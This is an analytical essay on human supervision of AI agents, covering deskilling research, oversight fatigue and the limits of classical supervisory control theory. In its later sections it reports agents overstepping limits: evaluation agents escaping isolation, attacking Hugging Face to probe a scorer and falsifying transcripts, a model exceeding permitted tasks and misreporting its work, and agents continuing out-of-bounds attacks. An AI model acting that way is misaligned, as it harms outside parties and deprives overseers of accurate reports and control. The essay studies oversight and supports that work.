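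Some developers on Reddit deliberately keep the knowledge in their own heads by reading the agent's code or still writing the tricky architectural parts themselves.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervisors' skills may decline just when they need them. Her argument begins with how designers divide the work. They automate the parts they know how to automate, which tend to be the easy ones, and leave the operator with the rest, which Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) calls an arbitrary collection of tasks.

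An operator who controls a process by hand knows how far to move a control and when. If she only monitors the process, she gets less practice and loses this skill. After long enough, a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced, according to *Ironies of automation* (2020), a summary on the programmer Adrian Colyer's blog.

A supervisor's knowledge deteriorates along with her manual skill. To deal with an unusual situation, she has to invent a strategy, which requires understanding how the process behaves. Bainbridge argues that people develop this understanding by acting on the process and seeing the effects, and that they recall it more easily if they use it often. Monitoring gives a supervisor little chance to act on the process or use what she knows about it.

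When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. Bainbridge concludes that the operator needs to be more skilled than average, and less busy, just when automation has left them out of practice. She writes that "perhaps the final irony" is that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in (quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic don't you think*, 2018). Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

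The argument needs some adjustment for agents, which don't take only the easy parts of a job. The manager also rarely has to finish the job by hand, because she can pause the run or restore a copy. Losing manual skill therefore matters less to her than it did to a plant operator, but losing knowledge matters at least as much, because she needs it to tell a good merge from a bad one.

### What pilots forget

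Research on pilots supports this distinction between touch and knowledge. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and fly by hand reasonably well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

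Arthur and colleagues (1998) found a similar difference when they pooled results from 53 articles on many kinds of skills. After more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than before, and they lost cognitive skills more readily than physical ones.

Casner and colleagues tested only sixteen pilots and didn't know how well they had flown before years of using automation. Still, the result is bad news for people who use agents, because their work is almost entirely the kind of thinking that the pilots found difficult. The result also suggests that a supervisor may keep more of her skill if she stays mentally engaged while the machine works instead of watching YouTube.

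### Learning less while producing more

An expert may lose a skill through lack of practice, or a beginner may never acquire it. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls the first "deskilling" and the second "never-skilling". Nearly all the recent experiments are about what people learn or understand while using AI, and most tested assistants rather than agents.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library new to them. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the complete code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

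The programmers with the assistant weren't significantly faster, and they scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. (Shen and Tamkin give this as 17%, but it is about 15% of the marks.) The gap was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to resolve them on their own, which probably helped them learn to debug. Missing out on that skill is a problem for supervisors, who need to find faults in code.

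Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four people who had it write all the code averaged 39%, the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, and the two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. But people chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have learned more with any tool, and two people are too few for a reliable average.

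Other studies of assistants also found better output without better understanding:

- In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), the 29 students who used AI averaged 89% on a coding assessment and the 26 who didn't averaged 69%. Immediately afterward, 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line from their own submission, compared with 85% of the others.
- Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, found that students did better at changing an existing program with GitHub Copilot but understood it no better. Those who understood more went back to look at code they had just written 4.7 times as often as those who understood less.
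- *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found no difference in how well people understood code with and without AI. People got most of the questions right in both conditions, which could have hidden an effect. With AI, their reaction times were 11.2% longer, a sign of greater mental load, and they stayed longer after the researchers took the AI away.

These results are less alarming than they may look. Supervisors don't need to recite code from memory, and not learning more from a task is different from losing what they already knew.

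In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe in which each player places two symbols per turn. Some students had an agent, based on GPT-4.1, that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students didn't know they would later answer 12 questions about their own code and then extend it without the agent.

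The students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately but scored much worse on the questions, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Among students with the chatbot, those who had done well on an earlier web programming test built better games. Weaker students with the agent built games as good as the stronger students' but understood them less well. An employer who saw only these games couldn't have told which students were able to check them.

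The agent users did slightly better at extending their games, because they started from better code. When Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally accurate, the chatbot users did better. That comparison is shaky, because someone who did well with only the chatbot was probably a stronger programmer than someone who did equally well with the agent, and a short test can't fully correct for this.

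The experiment is good evidence that a person can direct an agent to a working result without understanding that result. But it covers only one session and one small program, so it can't show whether months of supervising agents make an experienced programmer worse.

The evidence here is mainly people's own impressions. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about losing skills, and about missing what they used to pick up by accident while reading documentation to solve a hard problem. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision", because supervising Claude takes the coding skills that using Claude too much may erode. Others weren't concerned. One admitted to getting worse at software engineering but expected the skills to return if needed. The respondents weren't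 anonymous and worked for the company that makes the tool, so their answers are a rough guide at best.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and take it further, arguing that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires, including critical thinking, awareness of the situation and skill at the underlying task. They blame the design of current agents as well as human nature. Agents produce more material than anyone can follow, repeatedly ask for approval, and present their work in ways that suit the software more than the person.

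They also describe a possible feedback loop. Suppose the tired office manager approves a confident summary because it is easy to skim. If a developer treats her approval as a sign of good work and trains models on it, later models will learn to produce more such summaries, which will make her check even less. This could happen without any developer intending it.

Their paper is a position paper with no measurements of its own. The loop is a hypothesis, and much of the evidence they cite about lost abilities comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot. That evidence mostly shows what happens when people leave the work to a machine. It doesn't show that checking the machine's work does further damage, so the claim that delegation degrades the overseer would be easier to defend. Careful checking may even teach people something, as it seems to have done for the two programmers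 who questioned the assistant about its code.

But their remedies don't depend on the slogan. Some would make the supervisor think before she sees the agent's answer. For example, the manager could decide whether ten doubtful pairs of customer records are duplicates, then compare her decisions with the agent's. Others would measure how well she oversees the agent, by planting known errors for her to find or by tracking whether she spends less time on each review while approving just as much. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular work without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and separating the people who check the work from those who benefit when it passes.

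These measures have drawbacks, some of which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Tracking people's reviews is workplace surveillance, and a manager could misuse the data to judge performance. People may also dislike software that makes them think harder. Mitchell and colleagues also propose requiring explicit confirmation before consequential actions, but this will fail if it produces a stream of prompts like the ones Anthropic's testers approved. Planted errors and practice without AI look the most promising, because they don't rely on the supervisor noticing that her attention or skill has slipped.

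### What expertise adds

Losing knowledge matters only if supervisors still need it when they use agents. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions suggests that supervisors' knowledge still matters, though perhaps not the knowledge that programmers are afraid of losing.

Claude rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts had to enforce. The researchers then compared sessions that matched in kind, estimated value, month and subject.

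| Outcome | Novice | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| Success with verifiable evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Success with verifiable evidence after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Occupation made much less difference. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, and everyone else in about 26%. This counts against a simple version of the deskilling worry, that anyone who can't write code is helpless with a coding agent. A working knowledge of the problem brought most of the benefit, and deep expertise added only a little more.

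The ratings are partly circular, though. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, and passing tests counted as evidence of success. A user who asks for tests could score higher on both, even if her code is no better. This should affect the looser measure, partial success, less, and that measure shows the same pattern. The researchers also couldn't see what happened to the code after the session, so a program with a hidden fault could count as a success.

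The study also did not follow individuals to see whether their expertise grew or shrank. It shows how much knowledge helps people direct an agent, which is a reason to worry if that knowledge fades.

### Whether directing agents is a skill of its own

Supervisors seem to get better at parts of the job. Anthropic's engineers described learning what to delegate, usually work that was easy to check, self-contained or low in stakes, and delegating harder tasks as their trust grew. Writing clear instructions and deciding where to divide a job also seem to improve with practice. Some of this skill may not last, because the engineers found that the boundary of what to delegate moved whenever the models improved.

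Experience with agents does not appear to make people better at finding faults. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, better programmers caught more of the hidden faults, but people with more experience of agents did not. In the web game experiment, prior skill predicted how well students understood their code, whichever tool they had. A person could therefore become good at getting work out of agents while remaining poor at judging that work.

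Some of Anthropic's engineers think this is a passing concern. Programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand, and most stopped when higher-level languages took over the task, without obvious harm. But a compiler, which translates such a language into machine instructions, follows fixed rules and rarely makes mistakes, so programmers seldom need to check its output. An agent guesses at what its instructions leave out, so someone has to be able to recognize bad guesses until people can trust an agent as they trust a compiler.

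That person doesn't necessarily need to be able to do the agent's work. The office manager has never moved a database, but she can still see that two sisters aren't one customer. She needs to know the customers, and she learned much of what she knows by typing in their orders and answering their calls, work that a firm might give to an agent next. One of Anthropic's senior engineers made the same point about code. This engineer knows what a right answer should look like from having done software engineering "the hard way", and thought that a beginner would need deliberate effort to learn that.

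Bainbridge saw that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had learned by running the process by hand, and she didn't expect later generations of operators to have those skills. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who supervise AI agents also need to have done the work by hand. Researchers could have some beginners do the work by hand first and others only direct agents, then give both groups finished work with planted faults a year later. If the second group found as many faults as the first, that would suggest supervisors can learn what they need from directing agents alone.

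## Where open-ended work breaks the theory

To plant faults in finished work, a researcher has to know what counts as a fault. That isn't always possible in open-ended work, meaning work for which nobody can list the possible actions, states and standards of success in advance.

Classical researchers rarely had this problem. They studied plants, aircraft and simulators that engineers had built, so somebody could say which readings mattered, what the machine might do and when it had gone wrong. Many of their findings rest on four assumptions:

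- The process has known state variables, such as temperature or altitude.
- A standard shows when the process has deviated.
- The machine executes commands from a fixed repertoire.
- The supervisor can read the machine's condition from instruments that it doesn't write itself.

Different findings depend on different assumptions, so an agent that violates one assumption doesn't invalidate them all. A supervisor can also make some of these assumptions hold again, at least partly, by changing the conditions in which the agent works.

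### Knowing what to watch

Senders and Sheridan could calculate how often an operator should read a dial because somebody had already decided which dials to put on the panel. Their calculations don't help with a quantity the supervisor doesn't know about. Before the records job, the office manager might have decided to watch how many records were moved and how many were rejected, but she wouldn't have thought to check the second phone field, where the delivery instructions were.

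*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) explains why agents run into this problem more than earlier planning software did. Engineers gave a classical planner an explicit model of its world, with the possible states and the effect of each action, and the planner searched within that model. An agent has to work out part of the model while it acts, including which observations matter, what a tool will do and whether it can undo a step.

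The missing variables may also lie outside the computer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Stock, prices and cash are easy to list, and profit is a clear standard. Claude still lost money, partly because it gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. With better models and a second agent as "CEO", the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. But the same system lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The results depended on what customers thought to ask for, which changed with the customers.

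Gardhouse and her co-authors see a similar unstated assumption in the European Union's AI Act: that people can set meaningful bounds on an AI system when they deploy it, and that its risks then stay fairly stable.

An isolated environment helps by reducing the number of variables that can matter. If the manager runs the job on a copy of the new system that has no connection to mail or other services, she can ignore letters and mailing lists for the moment. But she still has to discover which of the remaining variables matter, and the copy may lack something that later causes trouble, as Anthropic's own office lacked the journalists.

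### Knowing what counts as an error

Mackworth could count the signals his observers missed because he had decided what a signal was. The figures on complacency also depend on a definition of error. A detection rate is the number of errors caught divided by the total number of errors, so it can't be calculated without a standard for what counts as an error. Without that standard, a manager who objects to one in twenty of an agent's choices could be vigilant, overly critical or inattentive.

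*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which no single action is clearly wrong. The head of a research group lets an agent handle her correspondence, including meeting requests. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But over a week, it mostly turns away students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would reject that pattern, but she couldn't find it by checking refusals one at a time.

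Suppose students sent 30 of the week's 100 requests, and the agent declined 15 of those and 5 of the other 70. That is half of the students' requests and about 7% of everyone else's. Anyone who saw those two rates would notice the problem, but someone would first have to think of grouping the requests by sender.

Tests set a standard only for the part of the work that someone has described. Foster distinguishes functional correctness, producing the right output for each input, from behavioural correctness, which concerns what an agent does over time in relation to its goals and limits. Most tests check functional correctness. A test could confirm that the secretary agent never books two meetings at once, but the agent would pass even if the students went without supervision.

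Somebody could also write a behavioural test, for example that the agent may not refuse any group of senders at more than twice the average rate. That would catch this pattern, but not an agent that accepted every student and gave each of them only ten minutes.

### Knowing what the machine can do

The mission leader in Miller's prototype knew what "Airfield Denial" involved. Much of the advice about delegation depends on this kind of shared repertoire, and so does testing before use. Foster points out that engineers can inspect a fixed policy before anyone relies on it, because the response to each situation already exists. But an agent has no course of action until someone gives it a goal, so engineers can test only the system that will generate one.

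Restricting an agent's tools doesn't make its behaviour predictable. An agent with ten tools can produce 10²⁰ different sequences of 20 actions, even if each tool does only one thing. Removing five tools still leaves about 10¹⁴. One of the tools is often a command line, which can run almost any program on the computer.

Restrictions are useful because they can rule out results, however the agent tries to reach them. Foster describes this with a "safety envelope", which an agent satisfies if every state it could reach, under any course of action it might generate, is acceptable. Proving this about a language model may be impossible in practice, so Foster recommends enforcing the most important limits outside the agent, in a mechanism small enough to verify. The agent's read-only account for the old database is one such mechanism. Somebody can check that the account can't write without having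 to predict what the agent will attempt.

But somebody has to decide what belongs in *S*<sub>safe</sub>. Withholding the mail program, for instance, wouldn't stop the new system's automatic welcome messages. Restrictions also won't stop the agent from doing an allowed thing badly. It needs permission to merge records, and that permission lets it merge the two sisters' records by mistake.

### Knowing whether to believe the report

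In the classical experiments on complacency, researchers set the automation's reliability themselves and knew exactly which faults it missed, so they could say that people checked too little. A plant operator can make a rougher judgement by comparing what the controller is doing with what the sensors show. Both judgements need evidence that doesn't come from the automation.

An agent usually writes the account of its own work. Baum and colleagues cite a live test by Shapira and colleagues, who catalogued eleven kinds of failure in deployed agents. In one kind, agents reported finishing a task when the system's state showed they hadn't.

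A gauge can show that a pump has failed as long as the same fault doesn't also break the gauge. But when an agent wrongly concludes that it has finished, the same error causes it to leave the work undone and report success.

A log kept by a system other than the agent restores much of what is missing. The manager's new database can record every change to every row, regardless of what the agent reports. She still needs time to read the log, and she can see from it that two records were merged but not whether they should have been.

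OpenAI now monitors its agents' full runs, including the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as it reasons before acting. This text can reveal intentions that no database would record. But because the model writes it, it is more like a subordinate's private notes than an instrument reading.

### What supervisors weren't watching for

An incident in July 2026 tested these safeguards. OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of agents. In theory, this work was easy to supervise because each agent had a defined task, an automatic scorer and an isolated environment.

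METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, later sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to investigate at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a few days, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway.

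Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks because of unintended flaws in the evaluation. So the standard was wrong for those tasks, and the agents put much of their effort into getting a passing score by other means.

A person checking the scores would have had no reason to look for any of this, because each score covered a single agent doing a single task. The harm came from contact between agents, work aimed at the scorer, and effects on an outside company. The isolation should have prevented the contact and the outside effects, but people who trust a barrier may stop watching the other side of it. The contents page of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the lesson that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

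People could have noticed the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would do something similar.

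The agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. All the falsification METR found was on a small scale, and the investigators could still reconstruct most of the events. They had more difficulty with the amount of material, which came to more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

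Monitoring worked better in September, though still imperfectly. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an agent that OpenAI was training without internet access. On 20 September, the agent got past that restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. An agent that acts once every ten seconds would take about 900 actions in that time.

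Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to launch the model in October. In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back, and it didn't always disclose accurately what it had done. The same model therefore had failures of both the repertoire and the instruments. Press reports give no rates, so it isn't clear how common either was.

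Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. This persistence may be part of the difficulty. People want an agent to try another way when something blocks it, but the obstacle may be a limit that somebody set on purpose. The office manager would want her agent to get around a rejected date format, but not a locked account.

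### Supervising before the run

Baum and colleagues make the most thorough case against applying the classical scheme unchanged to agents. They argue that Sheridan built it for "cyberphysical systems with clear ground truth", meaning computer-controlled physical machines whose true state somebody can establish. They add that more autonomy leaves the supervisor less to monitor. She loses the benefit of delegating if she checks every action, but if she checks only the overall pattern, she may recognize harm only after it has happened.

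Their answer is to move much of the supervision to the time before the agent acts. The person writes what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For the firm's invoices, the manager's agenda might include:

| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Move all open invoices. Accuracy matters more than speed. |
| Limits on authority | Change nothing in the old system. Don't contact customers. |
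| Considerations for unclear cases | Customers should never have to pay for our mistakes. |
| Triggers for calling a person | Stop if the total owed changes, or if more than ten invoices don't fit the rules. |

The agent then works within this agenda. Afterwards the manager inspects what it did, finds out what she forgot to mention, and revises the agenda for the next run. The head of the research group, for instance, may not realize that she expects students to come first until she sees a week in which they didn't.

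Baum and colleagues present their account as an extension of Sheridan's, and they match its phases to his five functions. Planning, teaching and learning matter more in their account, while monitoring and intervening are limited to the occasions specified in the agenda. Their argument therefore supports keeping Sheridan's overall division of the job, but it counts against carrying over the findings on continuous watching.

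The claim that autonomy leaves less to monitor also needs some qualification, because the manager can monitor a run without either reading every action or waiting for the final pattern. For example, the manager can check ten times during a run what share of phone numbers contain letters, without slowing the agent down. Baum and colleagues could treat this check as a trigger, but it would still be monitoring in Sheridan's sense, done by a program or a quick glance.

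A goal that changes during the run is a harder test for the proposal. Suppose the agent is halfway through the invoices when the firm's accountant calls to say paid invoices have to move too. Nothing in the data looks unusual, so no trigger fires. The manager has to interrupt the run, as a classical supervisor would.

Sometimes the goal changes because of what the agent finds during the run. The agent may find that one customer has been paying another's bills for years, and the manager may decide to sort this out before moving anything. A trigger for unfamiliar cases could help if the agent recognizes the case as unfamiliar. If it assumes that the two customers are one company, it will carry on.

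An agent's effort may also drift from its goal, as happened in July when agents turned from their tasks to the scorer. Foster asks whether an observation may change an agent's goal or only its beliefs about how to reach it, and notes that ordinary computing has no standard way to express this difference. A goal can be listed as fixed in an agenda, but only something outside the agent can check that it doesn't change.

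How much these changes matter depends on the length of a run. Suppose the manager's goals change at random, once every 40 working hours on average. The chance that a change arrives during a run of *T* hours is

1 − e^(−*T*/40)

For a 40-minute run that is about 1.7%, so she can safely wait and revise the agenda afterwards. It rises to 18% for an eight-hour run and 63% for a 40-hour run. She can split a long run into shorter ones and review the agenda in between, and Baum and colleagues allow for reviews within a session. But each review takes her attention, and if she reviews often enough, she is back to monitoring.

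The proposal also needs agents that respect limits stated in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI later released, in simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on software that other people rely on in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, it kept attacking simulated targets after the instructions had said that anything not listed was out of bounds. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the limits, then went ahead because the action seemed harmless or was not explicitly forbidden.

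The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Even so, the results show that a clear agenda isn't enough by itself. Baum and colleagues call this "compliance failure" and hold the provider responsible for it when the supervisor has done her part. They recommend postponing the use of an agent if nobody can make it follow its agenda. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that advice.

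The office manager can't run such tests, so she has to rely on the provider's. She may also trust a well-written agenda more than she should. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that documents and regular inspections can become a show of control that doesn't change what the agent does.

### Were the old plants ever closed?

Researchers in cognitive systems engineering would dispute the idea that engineers had listed everything that could happen in a classical plant. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who founded the field in the early 1980s, argued that researchers should study people and machines as one system that has to cope with events, including those its designers didn't foresee.

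Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied operators in nuclear and other plants, made unforeseen events central to his account of skill. In his 1983 scheme, operators handle routine movements by practised skill and familiar problems by rules. When no rule fits, they have to reason from their knowledge of how the plant works. Kim Vicente and Rasmussen later designed displays for events that are unfamiliar to the operator and unanticipated by the designer, which they considered the greatest threat to safety. Bainbridge's worry about operators having to invent a strategy in an emergency makes sense only in a plant that isn't closed.

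Even the instruments could mislead operators. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident reported in 1979 that a light on the panel showed that the signal holding a relief valve open had gone off. Operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. The light showed only what command had been sent, and an agent's status message often shows no more than that.

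This reply rules out a simple contrast between closed plants and open-ended agents, but it doesn't show that the two are equally hard to supervise. Vicente and Rasmussen could base their displays on physical laws that hold during every event, including those nobody has imagined, while many agents' supervisors have no such laws to rely on.

For example, if 10 litres a minute flow into a tank and 8 flow out through the pipe, the tank should gain 2 litres a minute. If it is losing 1 litre a minute instead, then 3 litres a minute are leaving some other way. The operator can work this out before she knows whether the cause is a crack or an open valve. An unforeseen event is much easier to detect when it must cause a mismatch with what a known law predicts.

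The customer records have a few laws like that. The original number of records must equal the sum of those moved, merged and left out, and the total money owed must be the same before and after. But no such law applies to judging whether two entries are the same person.

For three of the assumptions, plants and agents differ in degree. Foster describes a continuum from a fixed procedure to a policy with adjustable settings, then a planner, and finally a system that generates its behaviour freely. Foster also notes that a spacecraft was already making its own plans 25 years ago. The supervisor can also move an agent along the continuum. For example, a model with three tools and a disconnected copy of the data is closer to an autopilot than the same model with the firm's passwords.

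The assumption about instruments is where agentic AI comes closest to differing in kind from earlier machines. The light at Three Mile Island was misleading, but it would have been just as misleading with nobody reading it. In July, agents worked on altering their transcripts because they expected, wrongly according to METR's report, that a scorer would read them. Theories of management and contracts have long dealt with subordinates who adjust their reports to the inspector. Supervisory control theory took its name from management but had little reason to take up this problem, because equipment such as valves didn't adjust its readings to suit an inspector.

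### Three tasks compared

How far the classical findings apply therefore depends more on the job than on the agent. We can compare the move of customer records with two other jobs. In one, a programmer has an agent repair code that comes with a full set of tests. In the other, a manager asks for a report on whether a four-day week would raise her firm's output, and we will suppose that the evidence on this is still unsettled.

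| Assumption | Code with a full test suite | Customer records | Research report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known state variables | Mostly, in an isolated copy | In part: she knows the fields but not everything people have typed in them | No: finding out what matters is part of the job |
| A standard for errors | Yes, for whatever the tests cover | For totals, but not for doubtful merges | For quotations and figures, but not for the conclusion |
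| A fixed repertoire | Only with restricted access | Only with restricted access | Nearly: the agent searches, reads and writes |
| Independent instruments | Yes, if the agent can't change the tests | Yes: both databases | For the sources it cites, but not for those it left out |

Code satisfies the assumptions best. A program that the agent can't alter runs the tests, and a failed test means much the same to everyone. Findings about how often to check, how people respond to alarms and how many machines they can handle should apply reasonably well. But the programmer has to keep the tests out of the agent's reach, and nobody should take "full" literally. July's evaluation also had software tasks and an automatic scorer.

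In the records job, the manager has a standard and an independent source for the totals and the format of the phone numbers, so she can let a program check those. She can then focus on the merges and on fields whose contents she hasn't seen.

The research report is the safest of the three jobs in one respect, because an agent that can only search, read and write a document can't delete a table or send a letter to a customer. But it's also the job whose quality the manager is least able to supervise. Limits on tools mainly prevent harmful actions, which are a small risk in this job, and do less to help the manager judge the report.

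She can check some of it by comparing a sample of the cited studies with the report, but this can't show her which studies the agent should have cited and didn't.

She could estimate how many studies the agent missed by having a second agent search separately and comparing the lists. Suppose the first finds 40 relevant studies, the second finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The first agent has then found two-thirds of the second agent's studies. If it found the same share of all the relevant studies, there are about 60. The two agents have found 50 between them, so about ten are missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but two agents that use the same search engine will tend to find the same studies, which makes the estimate too low.

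Even with all 60 studies, the manager would have no standard for judging the conclusion. One careful reader might give more weight to the few studies that assigned firms to a four-day week at random, and another to the many that followed firms like hers. If the agent takes the second approach, its report can be accurate in every sentence and still lead her to a decision she would have rejected had she read the studies herself. She can have the agent explain both readings and what each depends on, but to choose well between them she would need to do some of the reading she had hoped to delegate.
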